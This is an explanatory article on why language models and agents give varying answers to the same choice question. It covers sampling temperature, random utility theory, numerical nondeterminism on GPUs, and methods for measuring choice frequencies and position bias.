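# Sampling temperature, ensembles and random choice in AI systems

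## Random choices by AI systems and what fixed preferences would predict

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, often gives different answers to the same question. Part of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each piece of text by a random draw. Small differences in hardware computation can also change an answer, as can combining several models or drafts into one reply. People also vary when they choose between the same options twice, and psychologists and economists have worked on explaining this since the 1920s. The same problem arises when a model is asked to choose between options. Its random choices might come from preferences that vary, from noise around a single preference, or from the lack of any stable preference.

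Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, give a simple example of a question with no correct answer. It asks for a choice between two financial portfolios. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%; Option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The choice depends on how much risk one will accept for a higher return. The reply must be "A" or "B" and nothing else. Suppose a model answers this question in 100 separate conversations, choosing "A" 70 times and "B" 30 times (these numbers are invented). What would a model with preferences have to be like to answer this way?

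### From scores to a choice

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token *i*, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature, which the model's operator can usually set. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

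At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. At a temperature of 1, a 70–30 split between "A" and "B" means the logit for "A" is about 0.85 higher than the logit for "B". With the same logits, the model would choose "A" about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60% of the time at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%. The 70% therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model, and anyone who reads it as a strength of preference needs to know the temperature. The formula also gives every token some probability, so the model will occasionally reply with neither letter.

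### Fixed rankings and the random utility model

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. The choice frequency of an option is the probability that the system chooses it from a given menu, or an estimate of that probability from repeated trials. One frequency from one menu is compatible with almost any theory of preference. Frequencies from several overlapping menus are more informative, because a preference between two portfolios should not change when a third is added.

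A fixed ranking orders all the options from best to worst and does not change with the menu, the labels or the order of presentation. A system that followed one fixed ranking without error would choose the same option from a given menu every time, so it could not produce a 70–30 split. The random utility model allows for the split by letting the ranking vary from one occasion to the next. For each choice, the system draws one ranking from a probability distribution over fixed rankings, which is the same for every menu, and takes the best available option in that ranking.

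Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, write how often an option is chosen from a menu as the total probability of all the rankings that place it above everything else on that menu. Three options have 6 possible rankings, and ten have more than 3.6 million.

In a simple example, only three of the six possible rankings of options a, b and c ever occur. The ranking a-b-c (a best, c worst) has probability 0.5, b-c-a has probability 0.3 and c-a-b has probability 0.2. When all three options are available, each is chosen as often as it ranks first, so the frequencies are 0.5 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.2 for c. If c is removed, a's frequency rises to 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, because a-b-c and c-a-b both place a above b. Only b-c-a places b above a, so b's frequency stays at 0.3. The same method gives the frequencies for the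 other two pairs.

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| {a, b} | 0.7 | 0.3 | – |
| {b, c} | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the choice frequency of an option already there. In the table, adding c to the menu {a, b} lowers the frequency of a from 0.7 to 0.5 and leaves b at 0.3. Any ranking that puts a first among the three options also puts a above b, so adding c can't raise the frequency of a. If an AI model chose a in 70% of trials from {a, b} and in 80% of trials from {a, b, c}, and the difference was too large to be due to chance, then no distribution over fixed rankings could account for its choices. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can satisfy regularity and still violate stricter conditions that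 combine frequencies from several menus.

The best-known random utility model is the Luce rule, under which the system chooses each option with probability proportional to a fixed weight. The Luce rule implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The example above violates this condition, because the odds of a over b are 5 to 3 when c is available and 7 to 3 when it is not. Under the Luce rule, a system with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would choose a from {a, b} with frequency 0.625, because c's share would be divided between a and b in proportion to their weights. In the example, a gets all of c's share because the only ranking with c first has a second.

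In a standard example from *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of the field, the economist Daniel McFadden (1976) imagines people who split evenly between a pony and a bicycle. A second bicycle, different only in colour, is then added. The Luce rule gives each of the three options a third, so the pony's share falls from a half to a third. It is far more plausible that half the people would still choose the pony and the rest would divide evenly between the bicycles. A distribution over rankings can represent this by giving a probability of one half to rankings with the pony first and one quarter to each of the two rankings with the pony last.

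Some recent work on AI uses "random utility" in narrower senses, which can mislead a reader who moves between papers. Buchanan and Foster treat the independence of irrelevant alternatives as a consequence of random utility. This holds for their version, in which the random shocks to different options are independent and follow one particular distribution, but the pony example shows that it is false in general. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the term only for noise around a single underlying ordering, which would exclude the three-ranking example.

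### Where the theory comes from

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens, such as samples of handwriting, on different occasions does not always reach the same verdict. He proposed that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, following a bell curve, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. How often one specimen beats another therefore indicates how far apart their typical values are. In his simplest case, where perceived excellence fluctuates equally and independently for every specimen, one that wins 70% of comparisons with a rival has a typical value about 0.74 standard deviations higher.

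The mathematician H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak replaced fluctuating values with fluctuating orderings. In *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, a 1959 discussion paper published in 1960, they asked what choice frequencies must look like if some distribution over orderings produces them. According to McFadden, they found the conditions for three or four options, and they also proved that every Luce rule is a random utility model. R. Duncan Luce had worked in the opposite direction in his 1959 book, assuming the independence of irrelevant alternatives as an axiom about frequencies and deriving the weights from it.

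McFadden turned these ideas into a practical statistical method. Buchanan and Foster equate the softmax formula with the model of human choice in McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but anyone with access to a language model's internals can read its logits directly.

### One distribution for every menu

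The random utility model requires the same probability distribution over rankings for every menu, and all of its empirical content depends on this requirement. If each menu could have its own distribution, the model could fit any choice frequencies. For each option on a menu, one could pick any ranking with that option on top and give it a probability equal to the option's observed frequency.

The impossible case above becomes possible if the distribution over rankings can change with the set of options. A probability of 0.7 on a-b-c and 0.3 on b-a-c makes the system choose a from {a, b} 70% of the time. A new distribution, with 0.8 on a-b-c, 0.1 on b-a-c and 0.1 on c-a-b, makes it choose a from {a, b, c} 80% of the time. Every choice then takes the best option in some ranking, so the claim that the system has preferences rules out no pattern of choices. If the distribution has to stay fixed,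 some patterns would contradict the claim. Chang and colleagues tested this fixed version on choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, and rejected it for both.

Softmax sampling does not guarantee that a model's choices fit fixed preferences. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding a random shock to each logit and taking the largest total, so the choice from any one prompt has a random utility representation. But changing the menu changes the prompt, and the model computes new logits for it. Nothing in the architecture keeps the gap between the logits for "A" and "B" constant when an Option C is added.

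A theory that lets the weights depend on the menu can still be good science if something else constrains it. Seror (2026), in *A Random Rule Model*, explains people's choices between pairs of lotteries as switching among twelve simple rules, one of which compares only the most likely outcomes. The weight on each rule varies with the menu, so the model can fit choices that violate the usual consistency conditions. It still makes testable predictions because Seror specifies the rules beforehand and uses a formula to tie their weights to observable features of the menu. On a dataset of several thousand lottery pairs, the model closed about 97% of the gap in prediction error between a neural-network version of expected utility theory and the most accurate benchmark. However, such a model estimates how often people use each rule, which is different from a distribution over preferences.

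### Four readings of a random choice

In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) list several responses to inconsistent choices. One is that some inconsistency is only apparent because the options differ, as winning a dollar now differs from winning a dollar ten minutes later. A reworded prompt may likewise present a language model with a different choice. When the options really are the same, there are still at least four ways to interpret inconsistent choices.

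A model's random choices may express a mix of rankings. It may prioritize safety on one occasion and return on another, each time choosing the portfolio that is better by that standard. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a theory of this kind for people in 1995. In their theory, as Braga describes it in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, each person has a set of preference orderings and draws one at random for each decision. McFadden notes that a person who redraws preferences every time is formally equivalent to a population with fixed but different preferences, from which the experimenter draws a new person for each question, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish the two.

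Another possibility is that the model has a single order of preference and sometimes fails to act on it. The random draw at a positive temperature is an obvious place for this failure to occur. Buchanan and Foster regard temperature this way, as noise added to a utility that the logits already record.

Random error around one ranking and a mix of several rankings can produce different choice frequencies. If equal noise affects every option, mistakes should be rarest between the options furthest apart. Davidson and Marschak call the resulting condition strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c with a frequency at least as high as the larger of those two. In the three-ranking example, a beats b with frequency 0.7 and b beats c with frequency 0.8, so a should beat c with a frequency of at least 0.8, but the actual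 figure is 0.5. A mix of rankings can produce these frequencies, while equal noise around one ranking cannot.

Real models show stronger versions of the pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes choices by gpt-oss-20b, a model from OpenAI, in dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. The model selected a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly selected the old woman over the athlete. No single ordering produces such a cycle, but a mix of orderings can. If a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b each have probability one third, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each two thirds of the time. However, frequencies that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity are compatible with both error and a mix, because Thurstone's fluctuating values also generate a distribution over rankings.

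A system may also randomise deliberately. In rock-paper-scissors a predictable player loses, and an assistant with one free appointment and two equally deserving applicants might toss a coin to be fair. The system then prefers the lottery to either option, and the result of a particular draw carries no information about which option is better. With a fair coin, each of two applicants is chosen half the time, and with a fair die, each of three is chosen a third of the time. Those frequencies fit the Luce rule perfectly, with equal weights, although they don't come from a ranking of the applicants.

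Finally, the system may have no preference, which differs from being indifferent. An indifferent chooser judges two portfolios equally good, so a small rise in the return on one should tip the choice. Davidson and Marschak considered treating every inconsistency as indifference, but observed that they would then probably find indifference everywhere. A system without a preference responds to something other than the merits of the options. For example, a model might always pick the first option in a list. If the experimenter shuffles the list before each trial, the model will pick each of two options half the time and each of three a third of the time, as with the fair coin and the fair die.

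### What makes a ranking evaluative

A good fit to fixed rankings therefore does not show what the rankings are about. A model that preferred the letter A to B, and B to C, whatever the letters stood for, would satisfy regularity on every menu of letters. A ranking is evaluative when it reflects how good the system judges the options to be, rather than their label, position or familiarity as text. Thurstone similarly required the experimenter to specify the attribute being judged, such as weight, greyness or excellence, before observers made any comparison.

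In the portfolio question, a language model's logit is a score for the letter "A" as the next piece of text, not for the portfolio it labels. It may be high because the safer portfolio is attractive, or because "A" is a common way for such a sentence to continue. Buchanan and Foster tested for this in their study of twelve models. One check requires that two labels for the same asset receive the same probability. Another requires that adding an asset plainly worse than one already on offer leave the odds between the original two unchanged. The models did worst on these two of the six checks, and moving an option to another position could change the value a model attached to it. But the content of the options clearly had some influence, because the same models reliably rejected assets that were worse on both risk and return and ranked the rest consistently. Buchanan and Foster conclude that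 the order of preference was fairly stable while its intensity was not.

An unstable intensity matters most when two options are close. The 70–30 split in the opening example needs a logit gap of only 0.85 at a temperature of 1, so a bonus of that size for the first position would produce the whole split if the model otherwise scored the two portfolios equally. Swapping the portfolios would reveal the bonus, because the model would then choose the safer one 30% of the time instead of 70%. The effect of familiarity is harder to remove, because if one portfolio bears the name of a famous fund, the name moves with it. The experimenter has to rewrite the descriptions to find out whether the model favours the investment or the wording.

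## Finding where the randomness enters

Suppose an agent answers the portfolio question and chooses "A" in 70 of 100 runs. An agent is a program that lets a language model call tools, such as a web search, and feeds the results back to it. The variation may come from the random draw of tokens, but the runs may also have retrieved different documents, or the provider may have updated the model halfway through. If the agent read different news in different runs, it may have applied one stable preference to different information, in which case its preferences need not be random.

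*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) divides an agent's run into layers where variation can enter. The software draws tokens at random, and the computation behind their probabilities can differ slightly between calls. The program around the model assembles the context, the full text the model receives, from instructions, conversation history, memory and retrieved documents. It then parses the reply into an action, and a tool or the outside world responds. Each response goes into the next context, so a difference at one layer can spread to all the others. The last layer is consequences, such as a refund granted in one run and refused in another, which no setting controls directly. The table gives a control for each of the other layers. Hydari and Iqbal treat model changes and numerical differences together, but the table separates them.

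| Layer | What to hold fixed | Where to look if choices still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Temperature at zero, or the seed | Numerical differences, the model version, the context |
| Numerical computation | Hardware, number format and batch size | The draw, the model version, the context |
| Model version and routing | One dated version of one model | The draw, numerical differences, the context |
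| Context | The exact text sent to the model | Anything inside the model call, or the parser |
| Parsing and retries | One saved reply, parsed repeatedly | Timeouts and stored state in the surrounding program |
| Tools and environment | Recorded tool results | The model call or the program around it |

### Start with the text the model received

A good first test is to save the complete context from one run and send it to the model many times. If the replies all agree, the variation came from outside the model call, and if they differ, at least part of it came from inside. Repeating only the user's question is not enough, because a date stamp, a reordered list of search results or a remark remembered from an earlier conversation changes the prompt. Comparing the saved contexts from past runs requires no new model calls and may be enough to find the source of the variation.

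The parser is worth testing separately because it can change how often each action occurs even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model replies "A" 60% of the time, "B" 30% of the time and unusably the other 10%. A program that retries until it gets a usable reply will report "A" in 67% of runs. A program that falls back on "A" after one failure will report it in 70%, and a tester who sees only the final action will mistake the effect of the programmer's fallback for the model's preference. Feeding one saved reply to the parser repeatedly should produce the same action each time. If it doesn't, the likely cause is a timeout or something the program stored between runs.

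Tools such as a database, a search index or a clock can also return something different each time, so the tester has to record the results from one run and replay them in later runs. If the agent's choices then stop varying, it was reacting to changes in those results, which is often what its owner wants.

### The random draw and the seed

Once the context is fixed, the next possible source of randomness is the draw of each token. The software uses a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting value called the seed. To choose each token, the generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token whose share of that interval contains the number. If "A" has a probability of 70% and "B" has 30%, a number below 0.7 gives "A" and any other number gives "B".

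Hydari and Iqbal explain why a seed can make sampled text repeat exactly. Two copies of a model with the same weights and the same context compute the same probabilities. The same seed then gives both copies the same random number, so they pick the same token and their contexts still match for the next one. The same holds for every later token, provided that equal contexts always produce exactly equal probabilities. A seed can't guarantee equal probabilities on a shared server, and it can't prevent a web page from changing or a provider from replacing the model.

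If fixing the seed removes the variation and changing the seed brings it back, the draw caused the variation. But a tester can't measure how often a model makes each choice with a fixed seed, because every run repeats the same draw. A hundred runs of the 70–30 model would return either all "A"s or all "B"s.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

Setting the temperature to zero is the other way to remove the draw. The softmax formula can't divide by a temperature of zero, so the software normally picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. Repeated runs can still differ, even though identical probabilities would give identical text. In two studies in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), the model Mistral Large had consistency rates of 0.973 and 0.911 across repeated runs at temperature zero, where 1 is perfect agreement. At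 a temperature of 1.5, the rates fell to 0.828 and 0.611.

The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on how the additions are grouped. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each addition produces 1004, which rounds down to 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up. A script in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and produced 102 different totals.

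A language model computes its logits from very long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among many cores. The division depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests the GPU is processing together. Providers batch requests from different users because this is faster. A large batch has enough sums for each core to compute whole sums on its own. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and add the partial results at the end. The GPU can therefore group the additions for the same prompt differently on a quiet server than on a busy one, which changes the logits slightly.

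*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads, so timing on the chip would decide the result. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quotes this explanation and rejects it as the main cause. In its test, a GPU that performed the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time, but multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows. If the lab is right, the server is deterministic given all the requests it is handling, but each user knows only about their own. Testers with their own server can check which explanation fits by sending one request at a time, with nothing else running. Variation would persist if timing caused it and disappear if batch size did.

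Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on whole texts. It asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model produced 80 different replies, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant routines, which group the additions in the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the differences, at least on that software.

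A slight change in the logits can change which token greedy decoding picks only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the replies can drift further apart. A 1,000-token reply has 1,000 places where this can start, compared with one in a one-letter answer. The 80 versions of Feynman's life are therefore a poor guide to how often a one-letter choice would change. The first difference between them was also only in wording, since Queens is part of New York City.

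### How much numerical precision matters

Yuan and colleagues measured how the effect depends on the number format. Most systems run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, while FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For one model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before answering, over 90% of the replies to 500 mathematics problems differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

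The scores varied much less than the texts. On those 500 problems, the model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about one percentage point across the set-ups, although some answers may have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, cancelling out. On AIME'24, a competition set with only 30 problems, the standard deviation was about nine points, or fewer than three answers.

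An example from the same experiments shows how large the numerical differences can be. Two runs gave the same text up to a point where the leading candidates were "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the logit for "have" in the first run, and the two were equal in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single logit rounded the other way could account for the whole difference.

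A shift of this size hardly matters for a sampled choice. At a temperature of 1, it would move a 70% frequency to between 67% and 73%, and shifts in both directions would average out. At temperature zero, it would not change that model's choice, because the logit for "A" leads by 0.85, far more than 0.125. If a model switches between "A" and "B" at temperature zero on an identical context because of numerical noise, the two logits must be almost equal, and at a temperature of 1 the model would choose each letter about half the time. Rounding is then enough to explain the switching, without supposing that the model's ranking varies.

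Numerical differences can also change sampled answers even when the seed is fixed. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to AIME'24 at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 runs per problem, on six combinations of batch size and GPU count. In FP32, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had exactly the same average score on all six. Fresh random draws would almost never produce this, so the runs presumably reused the same seeds. In BF16, the averages differed, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

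Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can remove most of this variation, but the model will use more memory or run more slowly. According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It kept the share of diverging replies below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant routines don't change the number format, but they are slower than standard software. A test job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 55 seconds with the first version of the routines and 42 with an improved one.

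### When the model changes between calls

A provider can replace a model or change its server software without changing the name that users see. Some services also route requests to different models, for example to a cheaper one when the question looks easy. Routing can also happen inside a single model, as in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the choice of sub-networks can depend on what else is in the batch and need not be random.

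To hold this layer fixed, a tester requests a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and logs any identifier returned with each reply. OpenAI has offered an identifier called the system fingerprint, which, according to the blogger zansara, exists so that users can notice such changes. Without an identifier, timing is the best clue, because a new version shifts the choice frequencies from a particular date onward, while batch effects vary from call to call. Testing one menu on Monday and another on Friday is therefore unwise. Mixing the menus in random order spreads the effect of any model change evenly across them.

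### What an outside tester can still control

Several providers' models no longer accept the settings these tests rely on. As early as October 2024, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) could not vary the temperature of OpenAI's o1, although it did so for other models. From August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, users of Claude Opus 4.1 could set either the temperature or top-p, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 supports neither setting. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* page dates that model to April 2026.

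An unsupported setting may be ignored or rejected, depending on the route the request takes. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. LiteLLM, a library that also connects programs to many providers, documents an error for Claude Fable 5.1 when the user requests a non-default temperature or top-p. The error is better for a tester, because someone whose request for temperature zero is silently ignored may report sampled variation as numerical noise. To check whether the setting works, a tester can ask a question with a known split of answers at two temperatures. A model that chooses "A" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 should choose it almost 99% of the time at 0.2, and fifty trials at each temperature are enough to tell.

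According to zansara's summary of its documentation, OpenAI promises only a best effort to repeat a seeded reply from its hosted models. These rules differ between models from the same company and change within months, so a tester has to check the documentation for the exact model on the day of the test and record what it allowed.

An outside tester who can't set the temperature or seed can still fix the context, replay the tool results, inspect the raw replies and repeat the question as often as the budget allows. These steps isolate the model call but don't separate the random draw from numerical noise within the call. For a one-letter answer this ambiguity is usually tolerable, because rounding shifts of the size that Yuan and colleagues observed would change a frequency by a few percentage points at most. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can separate the draw from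 the noise by repeating the call, because the software computes the probabilities before it draws. A tester who needs every control would have to run an open model on their own hardware.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure how much a hosted service's replies vary at temperature zero. Their "background temperature" is the temperature at which a noise-free model would vary as much as the service does. To estimate it, the tester sends each prompt to the service many times, runs a local reference model under stable conditions at a range of temperatures, and finds the temperature at which the two vary most similarly. Their pilot used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano as the service and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, as the reference. They generated 32 replies from the reference model to each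 of 200 questions at every temperature, and measured variation by the share of replies identical to the most common one.

A background temperature may help in comparing services, but using it in the softmax formula to predict choices would be a mistake, because sampling at any positive temperature can occasionally pick an unlikely token, whereas numerical noise only reverses near-ties. The estimate also depends on the reference model, since a model with many near-ties in its replies produces the same variation at a lower temperature.

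### A worked diagnosis

In this invented case, an investment agent receives the portfolio question, looks up the returns and risks of both portfolios, searches for recent news, and answers "A" or "B". In 100 runs at a temperature of 1, it chooses "A", the safer portfolio, 70 times. The tester sets the temperature to zero, checks that the setting works, and runs the agent another 100 times. This time it chooses "A" 65 times. The answers still vary without the random draw, and batch effects are one possible cause.

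The tester reads the logs first. The lookup tool returned the same figures in every run, and the parser passed on every reply unchanged, which rules out both. But the contexts differed. In the 65 runs at temperature zero where the agent chose "A", the context included an article about a fall in share prices. In the other 35, the news search timed out before it found the article.

To confirm this, the tester saves one context of each kind and sends each to the model 100 times. At temperature zero, the model always chooses "A" with the article and "B" without it, so batch effects are not changing the answer. At a temperature of 1, it chooses "A" 97 times with the article and 20 times without it. If the search finds the article in 65% of runs, the agent should choose "A" in 0.65 × 97% + 0.35 × 20% = 70% of runs, which matches the original figure.

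Most of the variation therefore comes from the search's time limit, and the rest comes from the random draw. If a longer limit always let the search finish, the frequency of "A" would rise to about 97%. The model did not choose "A" 70% of the time in either context, so the original figure does not measure the strength of any preference between the two portfolios. Much of the inconsistency was only apparent, in Davidson and Marschak's sense, because news of a falling market had changed the choice the model faced.

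## Measuring choice frequencies

Once the context, model version and settings are fixed, a tester can measure how often the model makes each choice. The tester can read the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token, which takes a single forward pass (one run of the prompt through the network), or collect many replies and count how many choose each option. For a one-letter answer the two methods should agree, so a model that gives "A" a probability of 70% should choose it in about 70 of 100 conversations.

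### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, use an example with two brands of nappies to show how much a single reply leaves out. Suppose a model always names the more probable brand. A price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 49% to 51% switches the answer from Huggies to Pampers, but one that raises it from 1% to 49% leaves the answer unchanged, even though its effect on the probability is far larger.

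Counting many replies would recover the difference. Sun and Zhang prove that counting replies and reading probabilities give the same result in the long run if the software samples at a temperature of 1 from the full vocabulary. In their study of simulated shoppers, reading probabilities took about a twentieth as much computation as counting replies. The saving is greater for a one-letter answer, because every run starts from the same text and gives the same probabilities, apart from numerical noise.

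*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) includes a check that suggests how coarse single-reply scores are. The study normally took one reply per prompt at temperature zero, so each of its 99 comparisons could have only one of five scores. When it took twenty replies per prompt at temperature 1, more than 90 of the 99 scores fell outside those five values. The correlation between the old and new scores was 0.47 in one test and 0.65 in another. Because the check changed both the temperature and the number of replies, it can't separate their effects.

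Reading probabilities assumes that the first token is the model's choice and that the service reveals the probability of every label. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it doesn't provide token probabilities, and the hosted models they tested returned only the 5, 8 or 20 most probable tokens. An option missing from a list of five may still have any probability up to that of the fifth token.

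Sampling assumes less about the model. The replies must be independent, which means using separate conversations without a fixed seed, and the parser must read them correctly. Sampling measures rare choices poorly, since an option that never appears in 300 replies could still have a frequency of about 1%.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) criticizes sampling for a different reason. In a pilot, a model named one destination in each of 300 separate calls at a temperature of 1, choosing Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Midway the other 3%. The paper counts this as a failure and instead has the model write out a whole distribution, which is much more varied. But 97% is the right answer for anyone who wants to know how often the model will choose O'Hare. A distribution that a model writes down need not match its choices. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models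 Mix?*, told models which probabilities to use when choosing between two letters, and none followed them reliably without a random number generator.

### Probability outside the menu

Suppose a model answering the portfolio question gives "A" a probability of 50% as the first token, "B" 20% and "I" 30%, where "I" begins a sentence such as "I would choose B". Most studies divide by the total probability of the valid labels, "A" and "B", which gives "A" 50/70, or 71%. This is the right frequency only if 71% of the replies beginning with "I" also choose "A". If four in five of them choose "B", the model chooses "A" in 56% of conversations. The first-token probabilities alone show only that the frequency is between 50% and 80%.

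The range is narrow when little probability falls outside the menu. For the five models Wasson and colleagues tested, the two labels together received between 98.4% and 99.99% of the probability on average. But in the portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster, Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens, even though the prompt ended with "I choose Option". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes a result from any analysis that needs the full distribution if the valid answers among the top five tokens have a total probability below 90%. Because any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, it helps to publish the total too, so that readers can work out the range themselves.

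The remedy depends on what the other tokens are. Buchanan and Foster mention that some models start with an asterisk to put the letter in bold, in which case the tester can read the probabilities one step later. A refusal is neither choice, so a tester should report its frequency separately. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes restricting the model's vocabulary to the valid options, which gives the same frequencies as dividing by the total but hides refusals. The paper also suggests reading the probabilities after a fixed opening phrase, which may reduce the problem but changes the text the model is responding to.

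*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresented the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and were more sensitive to prompt format than those answers were. This mismatch is less likely when the labels receive 99.99% of the probability, because the first token is then almost always the whole answer. Sampling a hundred replies takes little compute and can show whether the probabilities match the written answers.

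Variant spellings of an option are the same choice, so their probabilities should be added. A model's vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "A", "a" and "A" with a space before it. If "A" has 40%, "A" with a space has 20% and "B" has 35%, the model chooses A in 60/95, or 63%, of valid replies. A tester who overlooked the version with a space would report 40/75, or 53%. Buchanan and Foster found seven tokens for "A" and eight for "B" in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Because "a" is also an English word, it may begin a phrase instead of naming an option. Their prompt makes this unlikely by ending with "I choose Option".

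Numbered menus with ten or more options have a similar problem, because some models produce "23" as "2" followed by "3". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* calculates the probability of "23" by multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability that "3" follows it. It counts "2" as the answer only when the reply ends there.

### How many replies are enough

For a true frequency *p* and *n* independent replies, the 95% margin of error is approximately

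$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is largest when *p* is one half. The last column of the table gives the margin for the difference between two menus with *n* replies each, which is about 1.4 times as large.

| Replies per menu | Margin for one frequency | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 44 points |
| 120 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 480 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
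| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |

Ten replies provide very little information about a single pair of options. A model that chooses each option half the time will give a 7–3 split, or a more lopsided one, in about a third of such samples. If it is indifferent between three options and none of the three pairs ties, the majorities will form a cycle a quarter of the time, which could be mistaken for irrational preferences. Even ten identical replies are compatible with a true frequency of about 70%. The formula is unreliable for small samples near 0% or 100%, and in this case it gives a margin of zero.

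Small samples can still be useful when a study combines many pairs to estimate a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster took only 20 replies per menu from the hosted models to estimate each one's aversion to risk, but they used 400 menus and their mirror images, so much of the random error averaged out. They also suggest a more efficient design that starts with a broad first round and then uses most of the remaining replies on menus where the model is close to indifferent. Their results support claims about a model's general attitude to risk, but not about whether it prefers one particular portfolio to another.

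Foster collected 120 replies per question from each hosted model, ten to each of 12 versions of the question. The margin of error is 9 percentage points for the average across versions, but 31 for any single version. Ten replies are enough to distinguish a version that always produces one answer from one that always produces the other, but not one that produces an answer 40% of the time from one that produces it 60% of the time.

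Tests of regularity need larger samples because they compare two menus. In the first section's example of a violation, a's frequency rose from 70% to 80% when c was added to the menu. With about 140 replies per menu, the margin of error would be as large as that rise. A tester would need about 290 per menu for a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise. More replies reduce only the error from random draws, so even 2,000 replies to one prompt give the frequency only for that wording.

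### Position and label bias

A model may favour an option because of its place in the list or its letter label. Foster's 12 versions separate these effects by using three pairs of letters, assigning each pair both ways round and listing the options in both orders. Three open models showed different biases when they played a simple two-player game without reasoning first. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action in 78% of replies. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

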